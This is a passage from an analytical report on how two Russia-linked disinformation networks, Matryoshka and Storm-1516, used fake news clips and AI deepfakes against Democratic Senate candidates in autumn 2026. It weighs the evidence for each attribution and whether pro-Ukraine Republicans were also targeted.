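Warner and Himes had another reason to speak before the 2026 vote, because they feared that Trump would blame a defeat on foreign meddling. They worried that he might also use such claims to justify federal action such as seizing ballots and voting equipment, and they had even considered the possibility of an attempt to stop the new Congress from taking its seats in January. McDaniel (2026), in *Top 2 Democrats on Intel say they're preparing for Trump to claim*, reported that they presumed the president would make such claims.

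Some events supported this fear. In January 2026 the FBI searched the election hub of Fulton County, Georgia, with Gabbard present. *Top Intelligence Committee Democrats Demand Answers on Gabbard's Presence in Fulton County* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes a letter protesting her presence. On 16 July Himes, Carson and Castro (2026) reminded the heads of the intelligence agencies and the FBI of their legal duty to keep the committee informed, and warned them against using intelligence to support false claims about election security. By October Himes was more hopeful, because meetings with career officials had persuaded him that analysts would resist pressure to invent evidence.

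This fear makes disclosure more valuable but also riskier. If the agencies' view that nobody had attacked the voting system is public before the count, a president who later says otherwise has to explain what changed. But imprecise headlines about Russian "interference" can help someone who wants to claim that foreigners corrupted the result, and Warner and Himes could not control how others repeated their more careful wording.

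The opposing worry is that public warnings help the operators. If Russia's aim was chaos and distrust, as Himes said, a senior politician who announces on television that Russia is everywhere online may spread more distrust than the clips would have. The risk is greatest with posts that hardly anyone has seen, since denouncing them can give them their first real audience. The Senate Intelligence Committee, with Warner as its vice chair, concluded in 2020 that the Obama administration had held back in 2016 partly because it feared that public warnings would themselves undermine confidence in the election, and partly because of the heavily partisan atmosphere. The parties have argued about that decision ever since.

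Secrecy can also be legitimate, because a detailed warning can show Russia which of its messages the agencies are reading. Himes and Carson themselves insisted in July that any declassification should weigh the public interest against the risk to intelligence sources.

These objections are strongest against vague warnings. The 2024 statement on the Bucks County video identified one clip that was already spreading and said who had made it, so it gave the clip little extra publicity and told people exactly what to disbelieve. The roundtable, by contrast, gave listeners a reason to be suspicious but no guidance on what to suspect.

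Warner and Himes would have struggled to do better because they could not declassify the report or speak for the agencies, while the director of national intelligence could do both. Career officials could issue short public statements on dates set long before the campaign, after showing them to both parties' committee leaders. This would answer most of Crawford's objection because no politician would choose the excerpts or the timing. It would not satisfy the many people in both parties who distrust the agencies themselves after the disputes over 2016 and 2020.

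## Matryoshka's fake news reports and celebrity deepfakes

Matryoshka is the better documented of the two networks that researchers found attacking Democratic candidates in autumn 2026. It posts in public, and its methods have changed little since 2023. Researchers have good evidence that it made the September videos about Democrats, but they have not identified who runs it, and its connection to the Russian state is still an inference.

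### One network, several names

In January 2024 the news agency AFP and Antibot4Navalny, an anonymous research group whose Russian name means "Bot Blocker", described an anti-Ukrainian campaign in which dozens or even hundreds of fake accounts sent French organisations false stories to check. The group named the network Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting doll, because its bots hide behind one another and spread each story in layers, which makes the source harder to find. The group began by exposing disinformation about the late opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to *Fact check* (2026), an investigation by the German broadcaster DW.

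In June 2024, the Finnish software company CheckFirst gave the campaign its second name, Operation Overload. CheckFirst argued that the campaign aimed to overwhelm journalists and fact-checkers with fabricated stories, each of which takes time to verify. By then, the network had approached more than 800 research and media organisations, according to the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2024). Some researchers use a third name, Storm-1679, which is easy to confuse with Storm-1516.

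The network targeted elections in France and the United States in 2024 and Germany's federal election in 2025. It has also targeted votes in Moldova, Hungary and Armenia, and the Olympic Games in France. In the summer of 2026 it was targeting Sweden's general election, several German regional and local elections and the 2027 French presidential race. In *An old dog with no new tricks*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) in London, Maristany de las Casas (2026) counted 269 posts on X between 24 June and 1 September about the German regional and local votes. Many attacked candidates who were little known outside their own region. Police confirmed to DW that one of them, a student standing for the Left party in Saxony-Anhalt, was not a murder suspect.

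### How a fake report spreads

One September video carried CNN's logo and featured an American celebrity. It accused Roy Cooper, the Democratic Senate candidate in North Carolina, of wanting to let in another 12 to 15 million immigrants so that Americans could have cheap groceries, according to *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) from The Insider, an independent Russian news outlet. Studies of Matryoshka's German and Swedish campaigns that summer show how the network usually makes and circulates such clips.

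The makers start with real footage, which for several German videos came from Cameo, a service that sells short personal messages from celebrities. The real person speaks for a few seconds, then the video switches to stock footage or still images while an AI-generated imitation of the celebrity's voice delivers the false message. This probably saves the makers the harder job of matching the lips to the new words. Maristany de las Casas found that about 40% of the network's videos on the German elections seemed to have AI voiceovers, some imitating celebrities and others sounding like newsreaders.

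Accounts differ on how the September clips were altered. *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) describes real footage with manipulated audio, while Graphika describes real footage with added text. Both could be true of different clips. A clip with a cloned voice is a deepfake, but putting a false caption on real footage doesn't require AI, so the press's usual label of "AI-generated videos" may not fit all of them.

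Matryoshka puts the logos of real news outlets on its fake reports. The Insider's Russian edition notes that CNN has a reputation for favouring the Democrats. An attack on a Democrat is more damaging under CNN's name than under a conservative channel's, because it seems to come from a sympathetic outlet. The network also attributes its false claims to several outlets at once. On 18 August it published six videos attacking Sweden's governing parties, Ukraine and Germany, under the names of a Swedish newspaper, a French news agency, a German magazine and three international broadcasters, including DW. A viewer who saw several of them might think that newsrooms in different countries had independently reached the same conclusions.

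An account on X, which researchers call the seed account, then publishes the video with a one-sentence summary and tags a long list of news organisations (16 in one German post). The network also emails its fakes to fact-checkers and asks for verification, and even a debunking gives the clip publicity. It sent the Swedish videos to the Danish organisation TjekDet, for example.

A second set of accounts likes and reposts the video and generates views. Bloomberg later found that the view counts on the American clips were heavily inflated. Nazari and Smirnova report in *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* that accounts in both sets typically publish or promote a single item and then go quiet. Suspending them therefore does little to disrupt the operation, because they have usually already posted or promoted that item.

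NV reports that the September videos appeared on Bluesky as well as X. They probably stayed up for less time on Bluesky, since Nazari and Smirnova found that it now generally removes Matryoshka's posts before many people see them. X was slower to remove the Swedish videos. It rejected a complaint from the two researchers' organisations on 23 August and took the posts down the next day, six days after they first appeared.

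### The September videos

The Insider's Russian edition published the first details on 12 September, using material from Bot Blocker. At least eight posts on X had carried two videos each, 16 in all, with CNN's logo and the hashtags #midterms2026 and #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. The videos used footage of Sarah Jessica Parker, Christopher Lloyd, Alyson Hannigan, Julia Roberts and other actors. In most, the celebrity had supposedly learned something so disturbing about the Democrats that voting for them was no longer possible, and asked viewers to share the clip.

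The supposed discoveries included paedophilia, corruption, hormone therapy, the rejection of family and faith, and support for "the Zelensky regime". Only the last directly concerns the war. Its wording also sounds the least American, since "regime" is the Kremlin's usual word for Ukraine's government.

Bot Blocker's published warning is best dated to 12 September, when The Insider reported it. Meduza cites that article but dates the warning to early September and names Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher, while The Insider names only Roberts of the three. The Insider's list ends with "other celebrities", so Bot Blocker may well have seen the De Niro and Cher clips too. The claim that such clips began appearing on X in early September rests on a Bloomberg report of 16 October, which mentions all three celebrities and is excerpted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts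 On Fake Videos* (2026).

Another fake attributed criticism of Democrats over transgender issues to the actress Jamie Lee Curtis. Her representative denied that she had said it, according to Focus's summary of reporting by The New York Times.

Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections*, published on 21 September, covers a wider set of videos. Between 10 and 14 September, accounts on X accused nine Democratic politicians, most of them running for the Senate, of corruption, antisemitism and other misconduct. Some of the accounts seemed to have been used for something else before. X had suspended them by the time Graphika published. The New York Times reported that the two waves of mid-September videos also included claims about gay and transgender rights.

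These accusations don't form a coherent case against the Democrats. The charge of antisemitism might trouble voters who care about Israel or prejudice, while the material on hormone therapy and family was more likely to appeal to social conservatives. Maristany de las Casas saw the same approach, which he describes as "seeing what sticks", in Germany, where one Matryoshka account made four unrelated accusations against the same Left candidate within three weeks.

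Graphika also found videos that attacked the warnings about Russia. Fake reports in the style of the BBC and Politico, one dated 14 September, cited Brandy Zadrozny, a real journalist at the American news channel MS NOW. They falsely attributed to her claims that the Democrats were running a "false flag" disinformation campaign, or that "hysteria" about Russian interference was hurting the party. Others cited VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online. A fake CNN clip said that Parker, Lloyd, Roberts and other actors were suing over the unauthorised use of their likenesses.

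The lawsuit clip is strange because it told viewers that the earlier videos had used the actors without permission. The operators may have wanted to keep the story going after The Insider exposed it, or to get American reporters to check whether the lawsuit existed. Either motive would fit the network's habit of seeking newsrooms' attention, but Graphika's description of the clip doesn't establish why they made it. The Swedish campaign did something similar on 20 August, two days after its first videos, when a fake Euronews report called Russian election interference a myth spread by ruling parties.

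### What ties the videos to Matryoshka

Graphika assessed "with high confidence" that the American and German material came from Operation Overload and the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. It based this judgement on the characteristics of the posts and videos and on how they spread. This kind of attribution works best when the methods are unusual and several features recur together.

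Matryoshka also reuses its own material, which is harder to explain as imitation than tagging news organisations or copying a logo. Anybody can do those, so they prove little by themselves. On 1 September the network used Parker's Cameo footage in a campaign against the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, with the hashtag #StopMerzToday. Less than two weeks later Parker appeared in the videos about Democrats, again with a campaign hashtag. Maristany de las Casas also found that the network had used a manipulated clip of the actor James Marsters twice, first to oppose weapons for Ukraine and then to support dividing Germany. An imitator could have copied all this from earlier posts, but would have gained little by doing so.

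The accounts that shared the clips provide a more direct connection to the network. The Insider says it has links to the original posts, and material from Bot Blocker confirming that the accounts belong to the network. It withheld the links to avoid spreading the fakes, so readers can't check the best evidence against the accounts behind the celebrity clips. Graphika's separate finding partly makes up for this, because its researchers examined posts from the same days, with the same hashtag and some of the same actors, and named the same network.

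The timing also suggests that one set of operators moved between targets. Graphika found accounts on X spreading claims about German parties from 7 to 9 September, and accounts attacking American Democrats from the 10th. Jean Le Roux, a researcher quoted by The New York Times, thought this was the start of a campaign focused on the American elections. According to a summary of his comments by 24 Канал, a Ukrainian news channel, such content increased sharply right after the German and Swedish votes. That roughly fits Saxony-Anhalt, which voted on 6 September, but Berlin did not vote until the 20th.

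The timing of the September celebrity posts fits the attribution to Matryoshka less well. Maristany de las Casas found that Matryoshka posted only from Monday to Friday in the German campaign, but The Insider's English edition dates the celebrity posts to Friday 11 and Saturday 12 September. Those dates may be imprecise, since the Russian edition, published that Saturday evening, says only that the posts had appeared over the last two days. Otherwise, the operators departed from their weekday schedule. Neither possibility weakens the attribution much, because it rests on several other features.

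### Why some accounts blame Storm-1516

In *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections*, Gordon (2026) describes videos about celebrities and the Democrats, some with the #AllDemocratsAreCriminals hashtag and some featuring Julia Roberts. He traces them to "Russian state-sponsored organizations like Storm-1516." He also quotes Yuliia Dukach, an analyst at the private intelligence company Molfar, who says that Storm-1516 uses deepfakes to discredit celebrities and candidates.

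The researchers who examined the clips attribute them to Matryoshka instead. Bot Blocker connected the accounts to the network, and Graphika attributed the videos with the hashtag to it under its other name. Dukach's quoted remark is about Storm-1516's methods in general and doesn't mention the hashtag or any particular clip. Gordon himself later says that Bloomberg's investigation attributed the accounts to Matryoshka. On the available evidence, the celebrity clips with the hashtag belong to Matryoshka, and the attribution to Storm-1516 looks like a mix-up.

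The celebrity clips are easy to misattribute to Storm-1516 because it and Matryoshka both put fake videos about Democrats on X that autumn, using real people's faces. Bond describes Storm-1516 as staging scenes with actors and passing them to influencers who already have large followings, while Matryoshka relies mainly on borrowed logos and disposable accounts. Attributing the clips to Storm-1516 also implies a link to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. Storm-1516 reportedly has such a link, but nobody has established one for Matryoshka to the same standard.

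### The link to the Russian state

An incorrect party abbreviation is one of the better clues that Russian speakers work on Matryoshka. A Spanish-language post about candidates of Germany's Free Democratic Party, the FDP, called the party "SvDP". The abbreviation makes no sense in Spanish or German, but it matches the party's Russian name, *Svobodnaya demokraticheskaya partiya*, so the text probably passed through Russian before a person or program translated it into Spanish. The error is less likely to have been planted to frame Russia because it appeared in a minor post among hundreds, alongside other careless mistakes such as assigning candidates to the wrong party. It suggests that the operators speak Russian but doesn't show who employs them.

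The posting schedule suggests that the people running the accounts are paid. The German posts appeared only on weekdays, between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Central European time, and volunteers would be unlikely to take every weekend off. The posts often came in bursts about eight minutes apart, and three-fifths of them appeared between 3 p.m. and 7 p.m. The weekday schedule would suit an office in Moscow, which is an hour ahead, but also one in many other cities.

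The network's choice of targets also favours Russia. In Germany it attacked every significant party except the far-right AfD and the left-wing populist BSW, both of which want an end to EU sanctions on Russia. The September videos attacked Democrats and complained about support for Zelensky. A Russian government contractor would choose targets like these, but so would a private sympathiser with money, so the pattern doesn't prove that the Kremlin is responsible. Maristany de las Casas reasonably treats the German pattern as strengthening experts' suspicion of the Kremlin.

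The Foundation to Battle Injustice is the closest thing to a documentary link. On 7 September it published a supposed investigation accusing Merz of trying to "cleanse the electoral field" before the Berlin vote, and from that day to 9 September the accounts on X spread related claims about Germany's two main governing parties. The foundation is a named Russian organisation with a website, so it is far easier to investigate than a cluster of throwaway accounts. But Graphika's published timeline doesn't include a matching article about the American candidates. Prigozhin founded the organisation, but he died in 2023 and was a private businessman, however close to the Kremlin, so his role doesn't show that a state body directs it now.

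Technical evidence is thinner. According to DW, the Gnida Project, a group that investigates Russian disinformation, had found technical links between Storm-1516 and fake-media campaigns similar to Matryoshka's. Germany's domestic and foreign intelligence services have both attributed Storm-1516 to Russia, but extending that attribution to Matryoshka requires assuming that similar campaigns share an operator. Recorded Future judged that Matryoshka and Doppelganger, a campaign that the US Treasury traced to Russia's presidential administration, "likely" share organisational or operational similarities. It cited their overlapping techniques and audiences, and the time and resources they use. Two contractors with the same client might show these similarities, but so might two groups that copy each other.

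Julia Smirnova, of the Berlin research centre CeMAS, told DW that "with a very high degree of probability, this is a Russian campaign". She thought private companies skilled in digital marketing and political influence had probably run it for the Russian state. This would help explain why the evidence does not lead to a government office, since a contractor's staff would make the videos and the state would not need to handle any accounts. But DW reported in August 2026 that no definitive link to the Russian state had been established, and Nazari and Smirnova wrote the same month that the operators' identities were unknown. In September, Maristany de las Casas urged Germany's intelligence services to begin a formal attribution.

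Graphika calls the network "Russia-aligned", a weaker term than the "Kremlin-linked" in NV's summary of The New York Times. The classified US assessments may contain the missing evidence of a Kremlin link, but the published accounts don't show whether the agencies connected Matryoshka to the campaign that the Kremlin approved.

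## Storm-1516 and the videos about James Talarico

Storm-1516, the other network researchers found attacking Democrats in autumn 2026, has a better documented connection to the Russian state than Matryoshka. Its best-known videos of the campaign appeared on X on 20 October and falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual assault. Several research groups traced them to Storm-1516 within three days. Investigators in the United States and Europe had already linked the network to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, but nobody has published evidence that the GRU ordered the videos.

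### A stolen identity

In the two videos, a man speaking to the camera claims to be a former student of Talarico, who taught English at a San Antonio middle school from 2011 to 2013. The account that posted them used the name of a real former student. The fact-checking organisation Lead Stories reached him by phone the next day, and he said that he was not the man in the videos. He remembered Talarico as "a great teacher" who had never behaved improperly towards him or, as far as he had seen, anyone else.

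His denial is better evidence than any technical test, because the accusation has no source apart from the man in the videos.

The makers built their story around true details. Talarico did teach at that school, and the man whose name they used was in his class in 2011 and 2012. A viewer who looked up Talarico's career would have found that the place and the year matched. None of this required inside knowledge. The former student thought someone had taken pictures and posts from his Facebook page, and the X account's handle is almost identical to that page's username, which supports his suspicion.

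AI probably produced the whole performance. Lead Stories ran both videos through a detection tool made by the company Hive, which rated them 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated and classified the voice as synthetic. Detectors make mistakes, so these scores aren't conclusive, but the videos also show other signs of AI. The lips and face don't quite match the words, the body and background hardly move, and the voice is flat. The former student called it "very bad AI". Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College professor who studies deepfakes, also thought AI had likely generated the video, according to the Associated Press report *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (MPR News, 2026). Matryoshka's celebrity clips, by contrast, usually began with genuine footage.

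### How the videos spread

Early voting in Texas began on 19 October, the day before the videos appeared. A false accusation can do more damage at that point than a month earlier, because some people will vote before they hear the denial.

*Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), a partisan newsletter, gives the fullest description of the first hours. According to Shalev, someone opened the X account in September and waited a month before posting. Fifteen bots then shared the video at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. Shalev adds that the San Antonio police had no report of the alleged assault. Lead Stories and MPR News don't mention the bots or the larger account, so these details need more caution than the rest, though they match Storm-1516's usual methods.

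The threat-intelligence company Alethea counted more than 850,000 views in the first 24 hours, according to *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (YAC News, 2026). *Covert Russian election interference group targets James Talarico with disinformation campaign* (Koithan, 2026), a local report, cited a New York Times figure of close to a million. By 23 October, Meduza was reporting more than 1.3 million views for one post, though view counts on X are a poor guide to how many people watched.

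X removed the first posts and suspended the accounts behind them for breaking its rules, but it had not yet done so when Lead Stories examined the post on 21 October. Copies were still online on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares.

### The responses from Talarico and Paxton

Talarico's campaign did not immediately respond to Lead Stories. Its spokesman, JT Ennis, later told the Associated Press that powerful people were "slandering him with AI deepfakes, foreign bots, and conspiracy theories". Ennis did not name Russia in the quoted statement. He described the foreign videos and other attacks on Talarico as part of one effort to protect a corrupt political system.

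Talarico had faced other false or artificial material that autumn, some of it from his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton. In September Paxton ran an advertisement that used AI, and Talarico complained that it put "words in my mouth", according to CBS News' *James Talarico says Ken Paxton is "lying to the people of Texas"* (2026). Talarico promised not to use AI in his own advertising. In October, while Talarico was recovering from flu, Paxton's supporters claimed that he was being treated for mental illness in Ohio. White House officials and Elon Musk shared the debunked story, according to KETR's *How Ken Paxton and allies fanned a false conspiracy* (2026).

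Lead Stories and MPR News quote no response from Paxton to the 20 October videos, and neither suggests that his campaign was involved.

The earlier episodes show why a false story should not be attributed to Russia just because it hurts a Democrat. They also make Mark Warner's remark about AI advertisements at the roundtable harder to interpret. In Talarico's case, the remark fits Paxton's advertisement at least as well as an anonymous accusation on X.

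### From an invented witness to a real audience

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for the network. Microsoft uses "Storm" and a number for groups whose identity or origin it has not settled. Researchers at Clemson University first described the network's activity in 2023, when it was mainly attacking Ukraine's government.

Storm-1516's operators usually start by inventing a source, such as a whistleblower, a victim or a leaked document. An obscure account or a website posing as a local newspaper publishes the story first. Larger accounts and sites then repeat it, often citing one another, until readers see it from someone they already follow and can't tell where it began. Clemson's researchers call this "narrative laundering", according to Defense One's *How a Kremlin-linked group is trying to sway American votes*.

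In a typical example, which Microsoft exposed in September 2024, the network hired an actor to pose as the victim of a hit-and-run and blame Kamala Harris, then the Democratic presidential candidate. A website for a nonexistent San Francisco television station published the story, so anyone who searched for the claim would have found what looked like local reporting.

Clemson measured the spread of a laundered story about Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady. Prigozhin's Foundation to Battle Injustice published the story, which made false claims about her use of Western aid money. Within a week X users had written 52,732 posts about it, or 10.6% of that week's posts on the site about her or her husband. The count doesn't show how many of those users were real people or how many believed the story.

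Matryoshka gains credibility by using the logos of real news outlets, but those outlets can deny publishing the report. Storm-1516 more often relies on a supposed eyewitness, who can't issue a denial if he or she is invented. The Talarico videos instead used a real man's name. This made the story more convincing when people checked it, but it also allowed Lead Stories to phone him and disprove the videos within a day.

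Both use fake news reports, so a video's appearance is rarely enough to tell the two networks apart.

### Earlier elections

The closest precedent for the Talarico videos is an October 2024 clip about Tim Walz, Harris's running mate and a former schoolteacher. Like them, it showed a man posing as a former student and making a false accusation of abuse, and it used the identity of a real person, who told The Washington Post that he was not the man in the video. That month, US intelligence officials publicly blamed Russian influence actors for the material. Researchers also attributed the staged Bucks County ballot video to Storm-1516.

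Before Germany's federal election in February 2025, the network spread false accusations against leading politicians and fake videos of Leipzig ballot papers that left out the far-right AfD. Like the Bucks County clip, the ballot videos were meant to make right-wing voters think officials were cheating them.

Meduza lists Hungary and France among the other countries where Storm-1516 has been accused of interfering in elections. Hungary held a parliamentary election in April 2026, and in July the network was reported to be running a campaign against Édouard Philippe, a candidate for the French presidency. These cases suggest that the network kept working between American elections, but Meduza mentions them only in passing and doesn't say how strong the evidence is for either.

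### How firmly researchers attributed the videos

According to Meduza's summary, NBC News reported that Graphika, Alethea and Clemson had all identified Storm-1516 as the network behind the videos. The three did not all express the same certainty.

Graphika gave the firmest assessment. On 21 October it attributed the videos to Storm-1516 "with high confidence" and called them "very likely" deepfakes. "High confidence" describes how good Graphika thought its evidence was, and "very likely" describes how probable it thought the use of AI was. YAC News, Meduza and Vlasti.net repeat the attribution without giving Graphika's reasons, so their readers can't judge whether the confidence was justified.

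Darren Linvill, who has studied the network at Clemson since its early days, was more cautious and said the videos were "likely" its work. His reasons were that the videos resembled the network's clips from 2024 and that the accounts that shared them had previously shared other Storm-1516 material.

The Talarico videos' resemblance to the Walz video is weaker evidence of Storm-1516's involvement than the history of the accounts that shared them. American newspapers had covered the Walz video widely, so anyone with an AI video generator could have copied the idea two years later. A copycat would also have needed accounts that had previously shared Storm-1516 material to share the new videos, either by arrangement or by chance. This could happen by chance because an account that shares anything damaging to Democrats will sometimes pass on material from unrelated sources. Chance is a less likely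 explanation if many of these accounts posted the new videos early, but the Associated Press report doesn't include the number of accounts or how quickly they posted.

Alethea's role in identifying the network is the least clear. Meduza, following NBC, lists it among the groups that made the identification, but YAC News cites it only for the view count and credits the attribution to Graphika, Clemson and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Neither outlet reports how confident Alethea was.

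The agreement among these groups supports the attribution, because they compete with one another and would gain from exposing a rival's mistake. It is weaker evidence than three or four separate discoveries would be, since they all looked at the same posts and had learned to recognise Storm-1516 partly from each other's publications. On this evidence, Storm-1516 very probably made the videos. An American imitator could have made them instead, but that explanation would have to fit the history of the accounts.

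### The video about Sherrod Brown

A week after the Talarico videos, the Associated Press (AP) reported on another clip, aimed at Sherrod Brown, the Democrat running against Republican Jon Husted for the Senate in Ohio. It was made to look like a newscast and included photographs of former members of Brown's staff, among them a woman who had interned for him several years earlier. She told the AP that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". She was angry that the makers had used her name to harm her and Brown.

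Linvill thought this video was likely Storm-1516's work too. Its newscast format looks more like Matryoshka's, so the attribution depends mainly on the accounts that shared it. It also resembles the videos about Talarico and Walz in using a real person from the candidate's past.

The makers put less effort into the technology for the Brown video, which Farid called a "fairly low-tech fake", though he thought AI probably played some part in it. X again removed the first posts, but copies again survived.

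### The link to Russian military intelligence

The most detailed public evidence about who pays for Storm-1516 concerns the 2024 election. That October, The Washington Post reported on documents it attributed to a European intelligence service. According to the documents, a GRU officer had given money to the former Florida deputy sheriff in Moscow whose fake local news sites NewsGuard had traced. The documents also described his work with the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank founded by the nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin. The former deputy denied working for the Russian government.

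On 31 December 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the think tank and its director, Valery Korovin. It said the GRU had directed and financed their work against the American election, including a network of at least 100 websites. It also accused the think tank of manipulating a video to make baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate. The Treasury did not name the candidate, but its description fits the Walz video, which the makers of the Talarico videos seem to have used as a model.

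The French agency VIGINUM published a study in May 2025 of 77 Storm-1516 operations since August 2023, describing how accounts, websites and influencers had passed the stories along. It concluded that people and organisations close to the Russian government had taken part. It named the former deputy sheriff, Korovin's think tank and a suspected officer of GRU Unit 29155, which Western governments blame for sabotage and attempted assassinations in Europe. In December 2025 the German government publicly blamed Russia for Storm-1516's activity around the February election and summoned the Russian ambassador.

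The posts, the fake websites and the order in which accounts shared a story are mostly public or archived, so outsiders can check them. They show an organised network that attacks Ukraine and its Western supporters. The public case that the GRU funded and instructed the network depends on leaked documents and on governments that have not released their evidence. The French, American and German findings may also share sources, because allied services exchange intelligence and the same few names recur. Still, these governments named particular people and organisations, and Russia has not offered a specific rebuttal.

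Clemson's research suggests a different, though compatible, origin for Storm-1516. In a 2024 report, Clemson researchers said they believed that Storm-1516 and the Foundation to Battle Injustice belonged to "a common structure", with the foundation helping to distribute the network's stories. Both had hired West African actors to play Black Americans, and many of the same accounts spread their material. These similarities don't establish who was in charge. The GRU may have taken over people and methods from Prigozhin's organisations, or paid for a service they already offered.

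The same foundation appears in Graphika's attribution of the September videos about Democrats. Matryoshka and Storm-1516 may therefore be separate networks that share a distributor.

The GRU's involvement in the Talarico videos is inferred from two findings. Researchers concluded from the accounts and the style of the videos that Storm-1516 made them, and earlier investigations had found that the GRU paid and directed people who worked on Storm-1516's stories in 2024. If both findings are right and the arrangement had not changed, the GRU was probably behind the videos. But the network could have found another sponsor since then, or a contractor with standing instructions to attack Democrats might have chosen Talarico without asking anyone.

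US officials could have helped settle this, as they had with the Walz material in 2024, but CISA did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the videos. On the eve of the election, Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, found no statement from the FBI, CISA or the director of national intelligence blaming Russia for the videos.

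## Whether the targets were Ukraine's supporters in both parties

The Centre's most specific accusation is that Russia tried to discredit pro-Ukraine candidates of both parties. Outsiders can partly test this, because Matryoshka and Storm-1516 attacked candidates in public. All the candidates that researchers and reporters have named as the two networks' targets are Democrats. The claim about Republicans therefore depends on the classified report and on what Mark Warner and Jim Himes told reporters about it.

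### What the two lawmakers said about the targets

The news accounts probably disagree largely because the two speakers described the targets differently. Warner talked about Democrats, but he began the remark quoted in Landay's Reuters story with "I would argue", which sounds more like his own reading than a finding of the agencies. Himes spoke of a "bipartisan" focus on Ukraine's supporters. CBS News quoted that remark, but Landay's story left it out.

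Bond, writing for the American public broadcaster NPR, also said the two men had seen a report showing that Russia opposes candidates of either party who have backed Ukraine. McDaniel, who covered the roundtable for NPR, contributed to that article, so NPR probably did not take the point from Politico. DiMolfetta's headline gave the targets as "Democrats and Ukraine supporters". Counting CBS News and Politico, four newsrooms reported the point, so it is fairly certain that at least one of the lawmakers made it.

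It is less clear that the agencies had said the targets were Ukraine's supporters in both parties. Bond presented this as something the report showed. According to InternetUA, the lawmakers only supposed that supporters of Ukraine in both parties might become targets, and Meduza wrote that they believed Russia "could" target them. Gordon wrote that Russian operations had already targeted candidates who support Ukraine. InternetUA, Meduza and Gordon were all summarising the same Politico article. A prediction that Russia could target people in both parties would be consistent with Russia having attacked no Republicans by 21 October.

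Matishak gives a different account, in which Russia used support for Ukraine as a wedge issue. Russia could run such a campaign without a list of candidates to target, but it would need material about Ukraine policy. The September videos contained little about the policy beyond the complaint about "the Zelensky regime", and the accusation against James Talarico had nothing to do with the war.

Bond's word "opposes" may explain how Warner and Himes could both be right, since a government can oppose a candidate without making any videos about them. The agencies may have found that Moscow wanted Ukraine's supporters in both parties to lose, while its operators spent their time attacking Democrats. The Centre goes further by describing a campaign to discredit the candidates, which would mean Russia acted against them.

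### The candidates

According to NV, Matryoshka in September targeted the Democratic candidates in nine competitive Senate races. NV names only Jon Ossoff and identifies the other eight by state. The Insider names Roy Cooper, and the Associated Press article published by MPR News covers Sherrod Brown and Talarico. The last column of the table refers mainly to the Senate's 23 April 2024 vote on a foreign aid package that included about $61 billion for Ukraine.

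| Democratic candidate | Senate race | Network | Record on aid to Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Ossoff | Georgia | Matryoshka | Voted for the 2024 package |
| Sherrod Brown | Ohio | Matryoshka in September, probably Storm-1516 in October | Voted for the 2024 package |
| Roy Cooper | North Carolina | Matryoshka | Former governor, never voted on aid in Congress |
| James Talarico | Texas | Matryoshka in September, Storm-1516 in October | State legislator, never voted on aid in Congress |
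| Named only by state | Maine, New Hampshire, Alaska, Michigan, Iowa | Matryoshka | Not covered in NV's summary |

The nine Democrats whom Graphika counted are probably not quite the same people, since not all of them were running for the Senate.

Ossoff belongs on the list of targets because of what researchers found about Matryoshka. Warner's remark that fake AI advertisements were hurting Ossoff doesn't show that Russia targeted him, since at least one such advertisement was American. CBS News' *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff* describes a video in which Ossoff appears to mock farmers and defend a government shutdown. The campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman running for the Senate, released it.

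Both networks attacked the Democrats in Ohio and Texas. This overlap is weak evidence that one office in Moscow gave both networks their targets, because anyone who read American newspapers in the summer of 2026 could have picked out the same close races.

The list also favours operations that are easy to find. Matryoshka tags newsrooms and writes to fact-checkers, which makes its targets easy to identify. Researchers recognised Storm-1516's videos partly from accounts they were already watching. Bond notes that Russian operations increasingly pay influencers to spread their stories. If an operation paid an influencer with a conservative audience to criticise a Republican senator over Ukraine, the criticism might look like ordinary politics to everyone except the influencer.

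### The missing Republicans

The closest thing to public evidence of attacks on both parties is a statement by X. When the company announced in October that it had removed accounts, it said the networks behind them had tried to influence attitudes towards candidates and public figures with a range of political views, according to InternetUA. But the accounts were connected with China and Iran as well as Russia. Meta had already found Iranian accounts attacking Republicans that summer, so X's description could be accurate even if every Russian account it removed had attacked only Democrats.

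Russia could easily have found Republican supporters of Ukraine to target. In April 2024, 31 Republican senators voted for the aid package, including Susan Collins of Maine and Dan Sullivan of Alaska, whose seats were both up for election in 2026. Support for Ukraine had also survived elsewhere in the party. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on European policy, described a meeting that Meaghan Mobbs of the Independent Women's Forum, a conservative group, organised to show that Republicans had not abandoned Kyiv, and which committed Trump supporters attended.

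Maine and Alaska are therefore the most informative races on the list. Matryoshka was already active in both states, and if its operators had wanted to punish support for Ukraine, they could have attacked Susan Collins and Sullivan, who had both voted for aid. They attacked the Democrats instead, which could only have helped Republicans keep the two seats.

A defender of the Centre's claim could fairly reply that September is the wrong time to look. In a general election, damaging a pro-Ukraine Republican helps a Democrat who probably also supports Ukraine, so Russia gains little. In a primary, when a party chooses its candidate, the same attack could replace a supporter of aid with a sceptic. In Texas, for example, Ken Paxton beat John Cornyn, a sitting senator who had voted for the 2024 aid package, for the Republican nomination. None of the published findings about Matryoshka and Storm-1516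 suggests that Russia had any part in Cornyn's defeat. But they cover videos from September and October, months after Texas Republicans chose their nominee, so they can't show whether Russia worked against pro-Ukraine Republicans in the spring.

### Three explanations

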